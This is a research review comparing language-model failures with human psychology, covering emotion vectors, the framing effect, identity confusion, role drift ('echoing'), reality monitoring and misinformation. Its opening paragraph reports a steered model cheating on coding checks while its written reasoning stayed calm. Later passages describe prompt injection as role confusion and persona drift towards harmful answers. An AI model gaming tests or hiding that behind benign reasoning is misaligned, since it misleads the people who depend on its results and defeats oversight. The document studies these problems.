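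In another test, the model was given programming tasks whose checks it couldn't pass honestly. It cheated in about 5 percent of runs with strong steering against "desperate" and about 70 percent with strong steering towards it. In one example of steering towards "desperate", the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it cheated, so scoring the tone would not have revealed the cheating.

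These are the clearest cases of an emotion representation changing a decision, but they don't establish that a user's emotional wording would do the same. In the steering experiments the researchers supplied the vector themselves, and in the Tylenol test the facts changed along with the fear. The basement messages could be used to test whether wording affects a decision through the emotion representation. Researchers could first check whether the emotional version activates "afraid" more than the neutral one and leads to more recommendations to buy the pump. If it does, they could lower the vector's activation to its level in the neutral version. If the extra recommendations disappeared, the vector would be at least part of the cause.

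Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on that of people under an emotion and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that this doesn't imply the model feels anything. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects to the functional claim too, arguing that sorting situations and shaping outputs is only a small part of what emotions do. He adds that a single consistent pattern for each emotion matches people poorly, because the brain activity that accompanies an emotion varies in people.

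The vectors also become active for characters in stories and for the user's emotions, so an active "afraid" vector may only mean that the model is processing someone else's fear. Even if the vector concerned the model's own situation, it would show only how the model represents fear and what that representation does. Neither the vectors nor the anxiety scores can show whether there is any experience behind it.

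### Weaker framing in a foreign language

Emotion may play a role in framing even when the words are dry. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Keysar and colleagues that the framing effect seems to disappear when people face the problem in a foreign language. The usual explanation is that words like "die" carry less feeling in a language learned later in life, so they affect the choice less.

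Suri and colleagues suggest that learned word associations may explain part of the effect. They asked GPT-3.5 how a doctor would rate a medicine tested on 100 patients. When they wrote that 70 had improved, the model gave a rating of 5 out of 7 in all 11 runs. When they wrote that 30 had not improved, it gave a 4 every time. People's average ratings for the two wordings were 5.2 and 4.6. Suri and colleagues assume that a language model has no feelings, so they infer that patterns in language can be enough to produce the effect. If "did not improve" usually appears near poor verdicts, a reader may learn to associate the two, and would have learned that association less strongly in a foreign language.

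This was one question put to a model that is now very old. Suri and colleagues acknowledge two other possibilities. Language might cause the effect directly in models, while in people it triggers feelings that cause the effect. Or models might have learned concepts similar to the ones that cause the effect in people. The emotion vectors make the second possibility more plausible than it was in 2023, though Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in brains from those in a model.

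The accounts lead to different predictions for models. Models show the framing effect. If the effect depends on feeling and nothing in models plays that role, they shouldn't show it in any language, so either its cause in models is different or something in them stands in for feeling. If word associations are the cause, the effect should be stronger in languages that supplied more of the training text. If an internal emotion representation is the cause, the effect should shrink wherever that representation is less active, and steering the model to make it more active should restore the effect.

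A test would have to rule out poor comprehension. A model that half understands a question in Icelandic may answer more or less at random, which would also narrow the gap between its answers to the two wordings. Researchers would first need to confirm that the model can report the facts of each problem correctly. If a model links the Icelandic words to the same internal concepts as the English ones, the associations could carry over in full, and the effect might be equally strong in both languages.

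The test could be extended to people who read a foreign language for work every day but don't use it in their personal lives. They should have picked up many of the language's word associations but few of the feelings attached to its words. The framing effect should return in these readers if word associations cause it, but stay weak if emotional distance is what weakens it.

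## Models that get their own identity or role wrong

Researchers use "identity confusion" for three different errors. A model can misstate who it is, as when it names OpenAI as its maker although Alibaba built it. It can be deceived about who someone else is, as when an email assistant takes a stranger's message for the boss's. Or it can take on a role it shouldn't hold, as when an agent booking a room for a customer starts speaking for the hotel.

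People are often deceived about who someone else is, as in the gift card scam, but there is almost no human counterpart to a model that misstates its own identity. Slipping into a role is partly comparable, because people grow into the roles others give them.

### The first count of false claims

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count of models that misstate who they are, in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. They collected 77 questions about a model's name, maker, abilities and affiliations and put them to 27 models, most of them from 2023. They also translated questions so that models from English-speaking countries had to answer in Chinese and Chinese models in English. Seven of the 27 models (26 percent) made false claims, most often about who had created them.

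Questioning stopped as soon as a model gave one confused answer. The 26 percent is therefore the share of models that gave at least one confused answer to these questions, and it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see the error. The paper also reports six confused models in one passage and seven elsewhere.

Li and colleagues recommend better fine-tuning, partly because none of the four models they class as fine-tuned was confused about its identity. But if seven of 27 models are confused, none of four models picked at random would be confused about 28 percent of the time, so this result could be due to chance. The history of Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, is a better argument for training. Spark had once appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, and users suspected that it was ChatGPT under another name. By the time of the test, it answered every question about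 its identity with the same stock introduction.

To find out whether confused models were copies, Li and colleagues compared how they write. They gave the models questions from a public collection, counted how often each part of speech appeared in the answers, and calculated the distance between two models:

d = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here p and q are the two models' frequencies for each part of speech. If one model uses 25 percent nouns and 15 percent verbs and another uses 22 and 19 percent, the distance between them from those two categories alone is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Versions of the same model were close together. Some models from different companies, such as DeepSeek and Yi-34B, were also close, but they were less similar on other questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the confused models were distinct and had hallucinated their false identities.

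This test might catch a company that renames another company's model. It is much weaker evidence against partial copying, because a model trained on some of ChatGPT's answers could pick up its name and still have different habits of grammar. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a more precise way to recognise a model, using one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". With forty answers, the method identified the right model among 94 candidates 92.5 percent of the time. A customer who suspects a vendor has substituted a cheaper model can use it without relying on the model's description of itself. When 96 services were checked, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer.

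Li and colleagues also asked 208 users which tasks they would still give a model after various faults. The number of tasks fell by 35 to 41 percent after identity errors, depending on the type, compared with 28 percent after inconsistent answers and 14 percent after the model ranked 3.11 above 3.8. Educational use fell by more than 60 percent, while use for entertainment rose. About 30 percent of respondents thought a model that got its identity wrong might have plagiarised another. Respondents were reacting to imagined cases, and a single arithmetic error is a mild fault to compare with identity errors. Still, the survey suggests that users take a false name as a sign of a more serious problem.

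### Indirect questions in 2026

Many developers have since trained their models to answer "Who are you?" correctly. In *STEMMA* (August 2026), Krishna and Jain therefore asked this question indirectly, testing 16 models on 12 manually written prompts, three of which include an image. One prompt asks the model how the label on a museum exhibit about it would continue after "This creation was developed by". Another asks the model to decode a logical formula about the company that built it.

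Each prompt started ten separate conversations. If the model avoided the question, a second model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the conversation and sorted the result into one of four categories: a correct identity, a direct false claim, a hedged or fictional false claim, or no clear claim. Krishna and Jain report two rates:

strict rate = direct false claims / all conversations

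lenient rate = (direct + hedged or fictional false claims) / all conversations

Averaging their results over the prompts gives these strict rates for 11 of the models:

| Model | Direct false claims |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% |
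| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% |

The lenient rate reached 96 percent for MiniMax-M2.5, but it is less convincing than the strict rate, because a model that names Google as the culprit in a detective story may only be writing fiction. The strict rate has problems too. Krishna and Jain found that the judge did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones, and no humans labelled the conversations.

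Trick questions don't fully explain the high rates. One of the most effective prompts asked for a short poem, then told the model to write about who it really is and who created it, without adding false details. Five models gave a direct false answer in all ten conversations.

The false claims mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Krishna and Jain suspect the cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. The new model could then learn the stronger one's name along with its skills. They acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. The names could also have come from ordinary web pages, since these companies are among the most discussed AI developers. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same distilled answers, after deleting every mention of the stronger model's identity from one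 set. If the copy trained on the edited set still made the false claims, they would have to come from something other than those mentions.

Newer versions of Kimi and Qwen did far better than older ones, which suggests that developers can largely fix the problem. The evaluation included no Claude model and only one small OpenAI model, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of autumn 2026.

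### Where a model's answer comes from

A model has no direct way to look up its own name. It answers questions about its identity the same way it produces any other text, using patterns learned in training and whatever is in the context window.

In pretraining, a model sees different answers to the question of which assistant it is. The web contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, so a model that has learned to continue such text may introduce itself the same way. Developers then add training examples in which the assistant gives the right name and maker. If there are few such examples, or they cover only plain questions in one language, the model may go back to calling itself ChatGPT when someone asks differently. The system instructions can also state the model's identity, as they usually do on public chat websites.

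*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) showed how much depends on that last step. Through the API, which programmers use to connect to a model, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had no system instruction that named them. When the researchers asked the models which version of Claude they were, both readily answered Claude 2.0. Here, the leading question is a simpler explanation than copying.

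The researchers then gave GPT-4o lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and had it write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each one. An answer favoured GPT if it paired GPT with a pleasant word or Gemini with an unpleasant one:

| Condition | Answers favouring GPT |
|---|---|
| Public website | 98.4% |
| API, no identity stated | 52.7% |
| API, told it is ChatGPT | 94.3% |
| API, told it is Gemini | 0.2% |

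Without a stated identity, the result was close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Adding one line that stated the model's identity restored the preference, and a line that stated a false identity reversed it. The effect also appeared when the rival was a made-up model called Kingo. Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role-play, because in the tests they describe the bias largely remained after an instruction to be neutral. But a model could fail to be neutral while still playing ChatGPT, so this result doesn't rule out role-play.

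A person knows who she is from her memories, her relationships and a continuous life in one body, not from a sentence like that. A stranger who tells her she is someone else won't change whom she prefers. A model can give the correct name without any comparable knowledge. One line easily changes the answer, and this also helps explain why Aydin's guardrail, which told models to state their true role, worked almost completely.

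### Growing into a role

The best-known evidence that a role can take over a person's behavior is the Stanford prison experiment. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. They had planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days because guards were humiliating prisoners, some of whom had broken down. Textbooks long presented the experiment as proof that ordinary people become cruel when given a cruel role.

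Thibault Le Texier challenged that account in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), which draws on the study's archives. He found that the experimenters had coached the guards on the kind of prison they wanted. In one recording, the student acting as warden presses a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo maintained that the guards had no detailed instructions on how to treat prisoners. But the coaching makes it impossible to tell how much of the guards' behavior came from the role itself and how much came from doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

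Many tests of role adoption measure whether the model follows instructions. For example, a prompt tells a model to act as a doctor, and the researcher then scores it for acting as a doctor. A better test gives the model one role and checks whether it drifts into another without being asked.

### Agents that take over their partner's role

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at the software company Salesforce, reported in *Echoing*. They paired an AI buyer with an AI seller in more than 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent had its own private instructions and tools. In one example, the customer's agent began proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted the proposal without correcting the mistake.

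The researchers use the term "echoing" for an agent speaking or deciding as its partner should. GPT-4o read each completed conversation and identified the first message in which this happened. Its labels matched those of human reviewers in 91.1 percent of a sample of 150. The rate of echoing ranged from 5 to 70 percent depending on the model and the type of deal. GPT-5 echoed in 2 to 10 percent of conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64 to 73 percent. All these models are well behind those of autumn 2026.

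Reasoning reduced echoing only a little, from 37.7 percent of conversations to 32.8 percent, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. About 93 percent of all conversations ended in a completed deal, so a company that counted only completed deals would miss the problem.

The comparison with the prison experiment is weaker than it may seem, because the guards supposedly grew into their assigned role, while these agents abandoned theirs. Customer agents echoed more often than sellers, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training may favour the company's side of such conversations. If so, the customer's agent may be returning to the helpful service role it learned in training rather than copying its partner. One could test this by pairing it with a rude, unhelpful seller. The agent should become rude if it copies its partner, and helpful if it falls back on its training.

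Explicit warnings not to worry about the hotel's revenue reduced echoing in some models but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requiring every reply to begin with a separate field stating the agent's role worked better, and the echoing rate fell to 9 percent. But the researchers tried this only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models had trouble combining the format with tools. Comparing 9 percent with the overall average would therefore exaggerate the benefit, since the test left out the worst model.

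### A direction for the assistant persona

Echoing began after seven or eight turns on average. One proposed explanation is attention decay, in which the model gives less weight to its initial instructions as the conversation adds more text to process. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift from assigned roles within eight rounds of conversation and suggested this cause. If attention decay is the cause, drift should increase as the conversation gets longer.

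In *The Assistant Axis*, a study carried out with Anthropic, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three freely available models that were not at the frontier even then. Much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions, they averaged each model's activations while it played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They then subtracted this average from the model's average activations when it answered normally as an assistant.

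The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis. The further a model's activations lie along it, the more the model behaves as its usual assistant. A follow-up, *Many Are My Names* (2026), uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and doesn't assume that the persona is represented only there.

Steering a model along the axis can change what it claims to be. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it correctly said it was Qwen. When they steered it away from the assistant, it claimed to be "Alex Carter", a software developer with over ten years of experience. A false identity and an unwarranted role can have a common cause inside a model, although this doesn't establish that the false claims in STEMMA arise in the same way.

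To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user talked about emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. The latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but barely predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer. This fits poorly with attention decay, because the model's position depended more on the user's latest message than on its own previous position.

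Moving away from the assistant role also made harmful answers more likely, but the effect depended on the new role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant role, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The remedy, activation capping, acts only when the model strays too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the axis (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 10. At position 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6 units of v, which raises the position to 10.

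Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama when prompts assigned a malicious persona, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings using the same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. Capping requires access to the model's activations, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

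### Long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied much longer interactions, using real programming sessions of up to 9,643 steps. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded it, so the question couldn't influence the session itself. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant), and the researchers calculated:

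drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

For example, a model might say it has no favourite programming language after filler, but answer "Python" after a real session. In the main comparison, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30 points on coding questions. A September 2026 extension found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

Drift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards, which again counts against attention decay. Transcripts of unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the drift was not caused by the history of a particular session. The drift seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models close to the assistant persona. But saying "Python" is not a dangerous change of role, and Ding and colleagues measured how the answers sounded, whereas Lu and colleagues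 measured activations.

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Across 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of only 0.165 points, and five judging models disagreed about whether the gap was even positive. *SPASM* (2026) avoids using a judge's scores by calculating how far a later answer has moved from the first answer to the same question. But this measure counts any change in meaning, including one that new information justifies.

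A short reminder brought nearly all the models back to the top of Ding and colleagues' scale, but it told them they had no aesthetic preferences, which is close to the answer the judge rewarded. On separate tests of whether models kept to a required format, a reminder that didn't mention identity worked just as well. Ding and colleagues therefore see the remedy as a general reset of the model's manner.

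By contrast, the models' answers to direct questions about identity stayed near the top of the scale after both the filler and the real sessions. A model can therefore drift from its usual manner and still answer correctly when asked what it is.

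## Telling one's own words from someone else's

A model can answer correctly when asked what it is and still mix up who said what. Suppose an assistant suggests a budget of $5,000 for a trip and, twenty messages later, writes that the user set that budget. It has mistaken its own suggestion for the user's decision, which is different from drifting from its role or accepting a false claim that someone planted. This is a failure of what psychologists call reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one produced oneself from what came from outside.

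### How people judge where a memory came from

In experiments with John Bransford, the psychologist Marcia Johnson had people listen to short stories, one of them about a spy who threw a secret document into the fireplace. Many listeners later falsely recognised the statement that the spy burned the document, though the story didn't say so and the fire may not have been lit. They had inferred the burning and then remembered it as something they had heard. In *Reality Monitoring*, a column for fellow psychologists, Johnson recalls that such results made her wonder why people don't make these mistakes all the time. She and Carol Raye published their answer in 1981. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a broader framework that also covers eyewitness testimony.

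Their central claim is that a memory usually doesn't include a record of where it came from, so people infer its origin from its qualities. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sights, sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more of the thinking that produced them. Someone who remembers the colour of an envelope probably saw the letter, while someone who remembers struggling over the wording may only have planned to write it.

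These cues are often good enough, but they can mislead. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the harmless example of telling a joke to the person who told it to you. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin (1998) found that people more often claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined when it resembled, or was related to, something they had seen.

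The usual laboratory test uses familiar word pairs. The version in *Reality monitoring impairment in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction* has 144 pairs, such as "Bacon and Eggs", split into six rounds. In each round, 12 pairs appear in full and 12 show only the first letter of the second word. *Reality Monitoring and Metamemory in Adults with Autism Spectrum Conditions* gives the example "Batman and R____", for which the participant has to think of "Robin". Either the participant or the researcher reads the pair aloud. Later the participant sees only the first word and has to say whether its partner was "Seen or Imagined". Because the pairs are so familiar, participants nearly always imagine the same word they would have seen, so they can't tell from the word itself.

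People score well above chance on such tests, but they claim to have seen a word they imagined more often than the reverse. Psychologists call this an externalising bias. *Testing continuum models of psychosis* describes a way to separate this bias from forgetting, which works because participants can also answer that a word is new. Suppose a participant misjudges ten imagined words, calling six "seen" and four "new", and misjudges eight seen words, calling two "imagined" and six "new". Her externalising error rate is 6/10 and her internalising error rate is 2/8, so she has a clear externalising bias.

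Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, found that the bias didn't depend on how they presented the material or on what participants did while studying it. One explanation they offer is that people sometimes remember too little of the effort of producing a word to recognise it as their own, but their experiment couldn't confirm this.

### Six models take the test

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted the word-pair test for six downloadable models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, which had 12 or 27 billion weights and came in a standard version and a "QAT" version trained to tolerate less precise storage of its weights. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 (16×17B). None was a reasoning model, and none was a frontier model when the study appeared in July 2026.

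For a supplied word, the model received both words of a pair and had to copy the second. For an own word, it received the first word and a blank to fill with a word of its choice. People are given a first letter, but the model could choose almost any word. It also rated how related the two words were from 0 to 100, judged whether the second word was "external" or "internal", and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

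Ranjan and colleagues arranged these tasks in three ways:

| Arrangement | What the model does | When it judges the source |
|---|---|---|
| Single-Turn | All four tasks in one reply, with a fresh conversation for each pair | At once |
| Trial-Chain | The four tasks in four successive replies | Just after rating the pair |
| Episodic-Chain | Completes and rates 10 or 20 pairs, then judges them all | After the whole list |

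The first experiment compared Single-Turn with Trial-Chain. In both, all six models identified all of their own words, which isn't surprising, since the blank and the model's answer were only a few lines back. The models made more mistakes on supplied words. Llama 3.3 judged 94.4 percent of them correctly in Single-Turn and all of them in Trial-Chain, but the standard Gemma 3 12B judged only 47.9 percent correctly in Trial-Chain.

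### Reading hallucinations

Some of these errors began before the model made its judgment. A model given "bread" and "butter" might write "toast" when it should have copied "butter". Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. It is the reverse of a human hallucination in which a person hears her own inner speech as an external voice, because the model replaces a word it was given with one of its own.

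Gemma 3 12B made this error with 63.2 percent of supplied words in Single-Turn and 10.4 percent in Trial-Chain. Splitting the task into steps made copying more reliable for most of the models, but the standard Gemma 3 27B's error rate rose from zero to 14.6 percent.

If the model replaces a supplied word with "toast" and then answers "internal", the scoring counts an error, although "toast" was the model's own word. Gemma 3 12B seems to have done this. In Trial-Chain, it copied 129 of 144 supplied words correctly and judged the source of 69 of those correctly. Those 69 were its only correct answers for supplied words, so it must have answered "internal" for all 15 words it had replaced, which is hardly poor source monitoring.

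The other 60 errors are real source errors, because the model had copied the word correctly and still claimed it as its own. In Single-Turn, it identified the source of every word it had copied correctly. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that, excluding copying errors, accuracy was above 90 percent in every model for which they could make a reliable estimate. That figure is an average, so it doesn't show how badly this model did in Trial-Chain.

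### After a delay

The second experiment used the Episodic-Chain, which is closest to the human test. The models went through 4,800 conversations, 200 for each combination of model, list length and feedback. In half of the conversations, each new item began with a message about whether the previous answer was right. Average accuracy was as follows:

| | Own words | Supplied words | Mean of the two |
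|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models did twice as well on supplied words as on their own. It would be natural to conclude that they kept better track of what the user wrote. But a model that paid no attention to the pair and answered "external" three times out of four would score 75 percent on supplied words and 25 percent on its own. To separate that kind of bias from real discrimination, Ranjan and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory:

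d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of the model's own words that it labels "internal", and F is the share of supplied words that it wrongly labels "internal". The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For the inattentive model, H and F are both 25 percent, so d′ is 0.

Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ of about 0, meaning they could barely tell the two kinds of word apart. The gap between 38 and 76 percent comes largely from a bias towards answering "external". In an extreme case, the QAT version of Gemma 3 27B got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback.

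Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 after ten pairs and 1.62 after twenty. A d′ of 2 corresponds to about 84 percent correct for an unbiased judge. Llama 4 is larger in total but did no better than the small models on several measures. It is built from many sub-networks and uses only some of them at a time. Ranjan and colleagues therefore suggest that the size of the active part matters more than the total size. This is a guess, because the study included only one model of this type.

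### Why "external"?

Ranjan and colleagues think Johnson and Raye's account predicts the advantage for supplied words, because perceived items should carry richer detail. That seems hard to reconcile with a d′ of about 0. The account explains how people tell the two kinds of memory apart, imperfectly but well above chance, and most of these models didn't tell them apart at all.

The models had a usable cue of the kind the account describes. They rated their own words as more closely related to the first word than the supplied words were, by 12.8 points on average. In the first experiment, a model's ratings of the same kind of word typically varied by about 20 points. A judge who answered "internal" whenever the two words seemed closely related would therefore have been right roughly 62 percent of the time, with a d′ of about 0.6, but most of the models did worse.

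A simpler explanation is that the form of the question led the models to judge the wrong word. At the test, the model saw only the first word of each pair, which the user had always supplied. A model that judged that word instead of its missing partner would answer "external" every time, much as the QAT version of Gemma 3 27B did. The order of the answer options made no clear difference to accuracy, so a habit of picking the first option can't be the cause. One could test the explanation by asking the model to write out the second word before judging its source. If accuracy rose sharply, the models had probably misread the question or failed to look up the pair.

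### The words are still there

A person taking the word-pair test has to recall the list from memory, whereas the model's earlier words should still be in its context window. If the model came up with the second word, the user's message shows the first word followed by a blank, which the model's reply fills in. If the user supplied the second word, the user's message shows both words and the reply repeats the second. To answer correctly, the model only has to find the first word in the user's message and check whether a blank or a word follows it. A person with a printout of the conversation would rarely get this wrong.

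So the failure resembles the made-up case of the television interview, in which the model confused two documents it could still read. It isn't forgetting in the human sense. The model's own replies may add to the confusion, because they look the same whether it invented a word or copied it. In both cases, its reply contains "butter" and a rating, and only the user's message differs.

The models also had little room to look anything up, because the format allowed only a judgment and a confidence rating. A reasoning model could first quote the relevant message, which might make the task almost trivial, and a frontier model might not need to. The 38 percent therefore does not indicate how the leading systems of autumn 2026 would do.

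The evidence that the words were still available to the models is incomplete. Ranjan and colleagues used the default context window length in their software, Ollama, and don't report checking that the longest conversations fitted. If Ollama dropped the earliest messages, the models could only guess about the words in them. This is unlikely to have happened with ten short pairs and no feedback, where most models already had a d′ near 0. It is more likely with twenty pairs and feedback, because every message then contained several extra sentences.

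### Feedback and confidence

During the test, the models received feedback on whether their last judgment was right and what the correct source was. This removed the gap in accuracy between their own words and supplied words, but the mean of the two accuracies fell slightly, from 57.4 to 56.6 percent. On average, the models became less inclined to answer "external" but no better at telling the words apart.

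The average combines very different reactions from individual models. With ten pairs, Llama 3.3 improved from a d′ of 2.01 to 2.28, while Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95. A negative d′ means that the model distinguished the two kinds of word but tended to give them the wrong labels. If all its answers were reversed, Gemma would have been right about two thirds of the time. It is unknown why feedback had this effect.

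Feedback also made copying worse, multiplying the odds of a reading hallucination by 3.7 with ten pairs and by about 5.7 with twenty. The cause could be the corrections themselves or just the additional text. Irrelevant feedback of the same length would help to distinguish the two.

People seem to respond better to feedback than models do. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024), in the conference abstract *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, report that feedback on accuracy, compared with feedback on speed, helped people identify imagined items and improved their judgments of their own performance on those items. The model results, though, come from a comparison with no feedback.

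A model that can't tell its own words from someone else's would do less harm if it sounded unsure when it was wrong. In the first experiment, the models were generally more confident when they were right. After the delay, that link disappeared, and average confidence in right and wrong answers within the same conversation differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. Confidence depended mostly on which model gave the answer.

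Llama 3.3's accuracy, measured by d′, was best with feedback and ten pairs, but its wrong answers in that condition tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. Ranjan and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.34.

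Part of this comes from pooling the model's own words with supplied ones. If a model gives a confidence rating of 5 to every judgment about one kind of word and 3 to every judgment about the other, and makes most of its mistakes on the first kind, its wrong answers will look more confident even though its ratings don't depend on whether a particular judgment is wrong. Among supplied words alone, Llama 3.3's confidence actually became a better guide to its accuracy with feedback.

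### The human data set

Ranjan and colleagues took their word pairs from an earlier experiment with people and used its results as their human baseline. Those participants showed the externalising bias. Their confidence tracked their accuracy better for perceived words than for imagined ones, where they were as confident when wrong as when right. Ranjan and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this group and describe the comparison as qualitative, so it can show only whether people and models follow similar patterns.

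After a delay, the models made the same kind of error as people, calling their own words external. This supports carry-over in the weakest sense for these six models, but the conditions and size of the effect don't match. People in such tests can tell the two sources apart, while most of the models couldn't. Garrison and colleagues found a stable bias in people, but the models' bias changed direction. In the first experiment, whenever the models were wrong, they had labeled a supplied word as their own. Human tests also often let people answer that a word is new, whereas the models had to choose between "external" and "internal" even if they had failed to find the pair.

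Ranjan and colleagues see another difference between people and models in the effect of relatedness. Henkel and Franklin found that relatedness makes people more likely to confuse imagined and perceived items. In the first experiment with the models, the odds of a copying error were about a quarter lower for a pair rated 50 points higher in relatedness. But copying a word is a different task from judging its source, and in the second experiment relatedness had almost no effect on source judgments.

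### Role labels as a record of source

On Johnson's account, human memories have no tag that records their origin. A language model's input does have role labels that mark where text came from, and reasoning models have a separate label for their own working. The labels also indicate how much authority the text should have. The developer's instructions normally outrank the user's, and the model should treat a web page returned by a tool as information, not as instructions.

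A label records how text reached the model, which doesn't always show who wrote it. If a user pastes in a newspaper article, the journalist's words appear under the user's label. If the assistant saves a summary to a file and later opens it, its own words appear under a tool label. In the word-pair test, the copied word appears under both the user's label and the model's, so even a model that read every label correctly would still have to work out which appearance came first.

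Models also have to learn what the labels mean. In ordinary training conversations, a text's label and style usually match, because users mostly ask, assistants mostly explain, and tools often return tables or code. A model can do well on these conversations by relying on either cue. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models' internal representations of who is speaking followed the style of a text more than its label. They also cite earlier studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. The model might have failed to register the new label, or registered it and given it no weight, and the output alone doesn't show which.

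If style does outweigh the label, models are more like people here than their design suggests, because they judge who wrote a text by its qualities even when it is labeled. Style can't fully explain the results of the word-pair test, though, because a single word such as "butter" has almost no style.

This could be tested further with everyday material. A user could paste in a paragraph that an assistant wrote for her last week and, a few messages later, ask whether she or the assistant had brought it into the conversation. The paragraph would be labeled as the user's but written in the assistant's style. The researcher would repeat this with a paragraph in the user's own style, and then with each paragraph placed in an earlier assistant reply instead. A model that relies on the labels should answer correctly in all four cases, while one that relies on style should answer incorrectly in the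 two where style and label disagree.

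## Accepting false claims planted in the conversation

A model that misjudges who wrote a text may do no harm if the text is true, but the danger is greater if the model repeats a falsehood from the text as fact. The closest human counterpart is the misinformation effect, in which people report a false detail about an event as fact because someone suggested it to them afterward.

### Leading questions about a car crash

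In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, using a different verb for some students. Average estimates ranged from about 32 miles per hour for "contacted" to more than 40 for "smashed". In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of a crash and were asked a week later whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 32 percent of those who had earlier been asked about cars that "smashed" said yes, compared with 14 percent of those asked about cars that "hit" and 12 percent of those not asked about speed.

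In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978), Loftus, Miller and Burns showed 195 students slides of a red Datsun stopping at an intersection with either a stop sign or a yield sign. A later question mentioned one of the signs in passing, and for half of the students it was the wrong one. The students then tried to pick the slide they had seen from a pair, one with each sign. They chose correctly 75 percent of the time if the question had named the right sign, and 41 percent if it had named the wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the false suggestion had drawn people towards the wrong slide.

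Loftus and her colleagues thought the suggestion had changed the memory itself. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza, in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985), objected that people could get the same scores even if the suggestion left their memories intact. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 people remember the stop sign and the other 50 never noticed it.

- Without a false suggestion, the 50 who remember choose correctly and half of the others guess correctly, for a total of 75.
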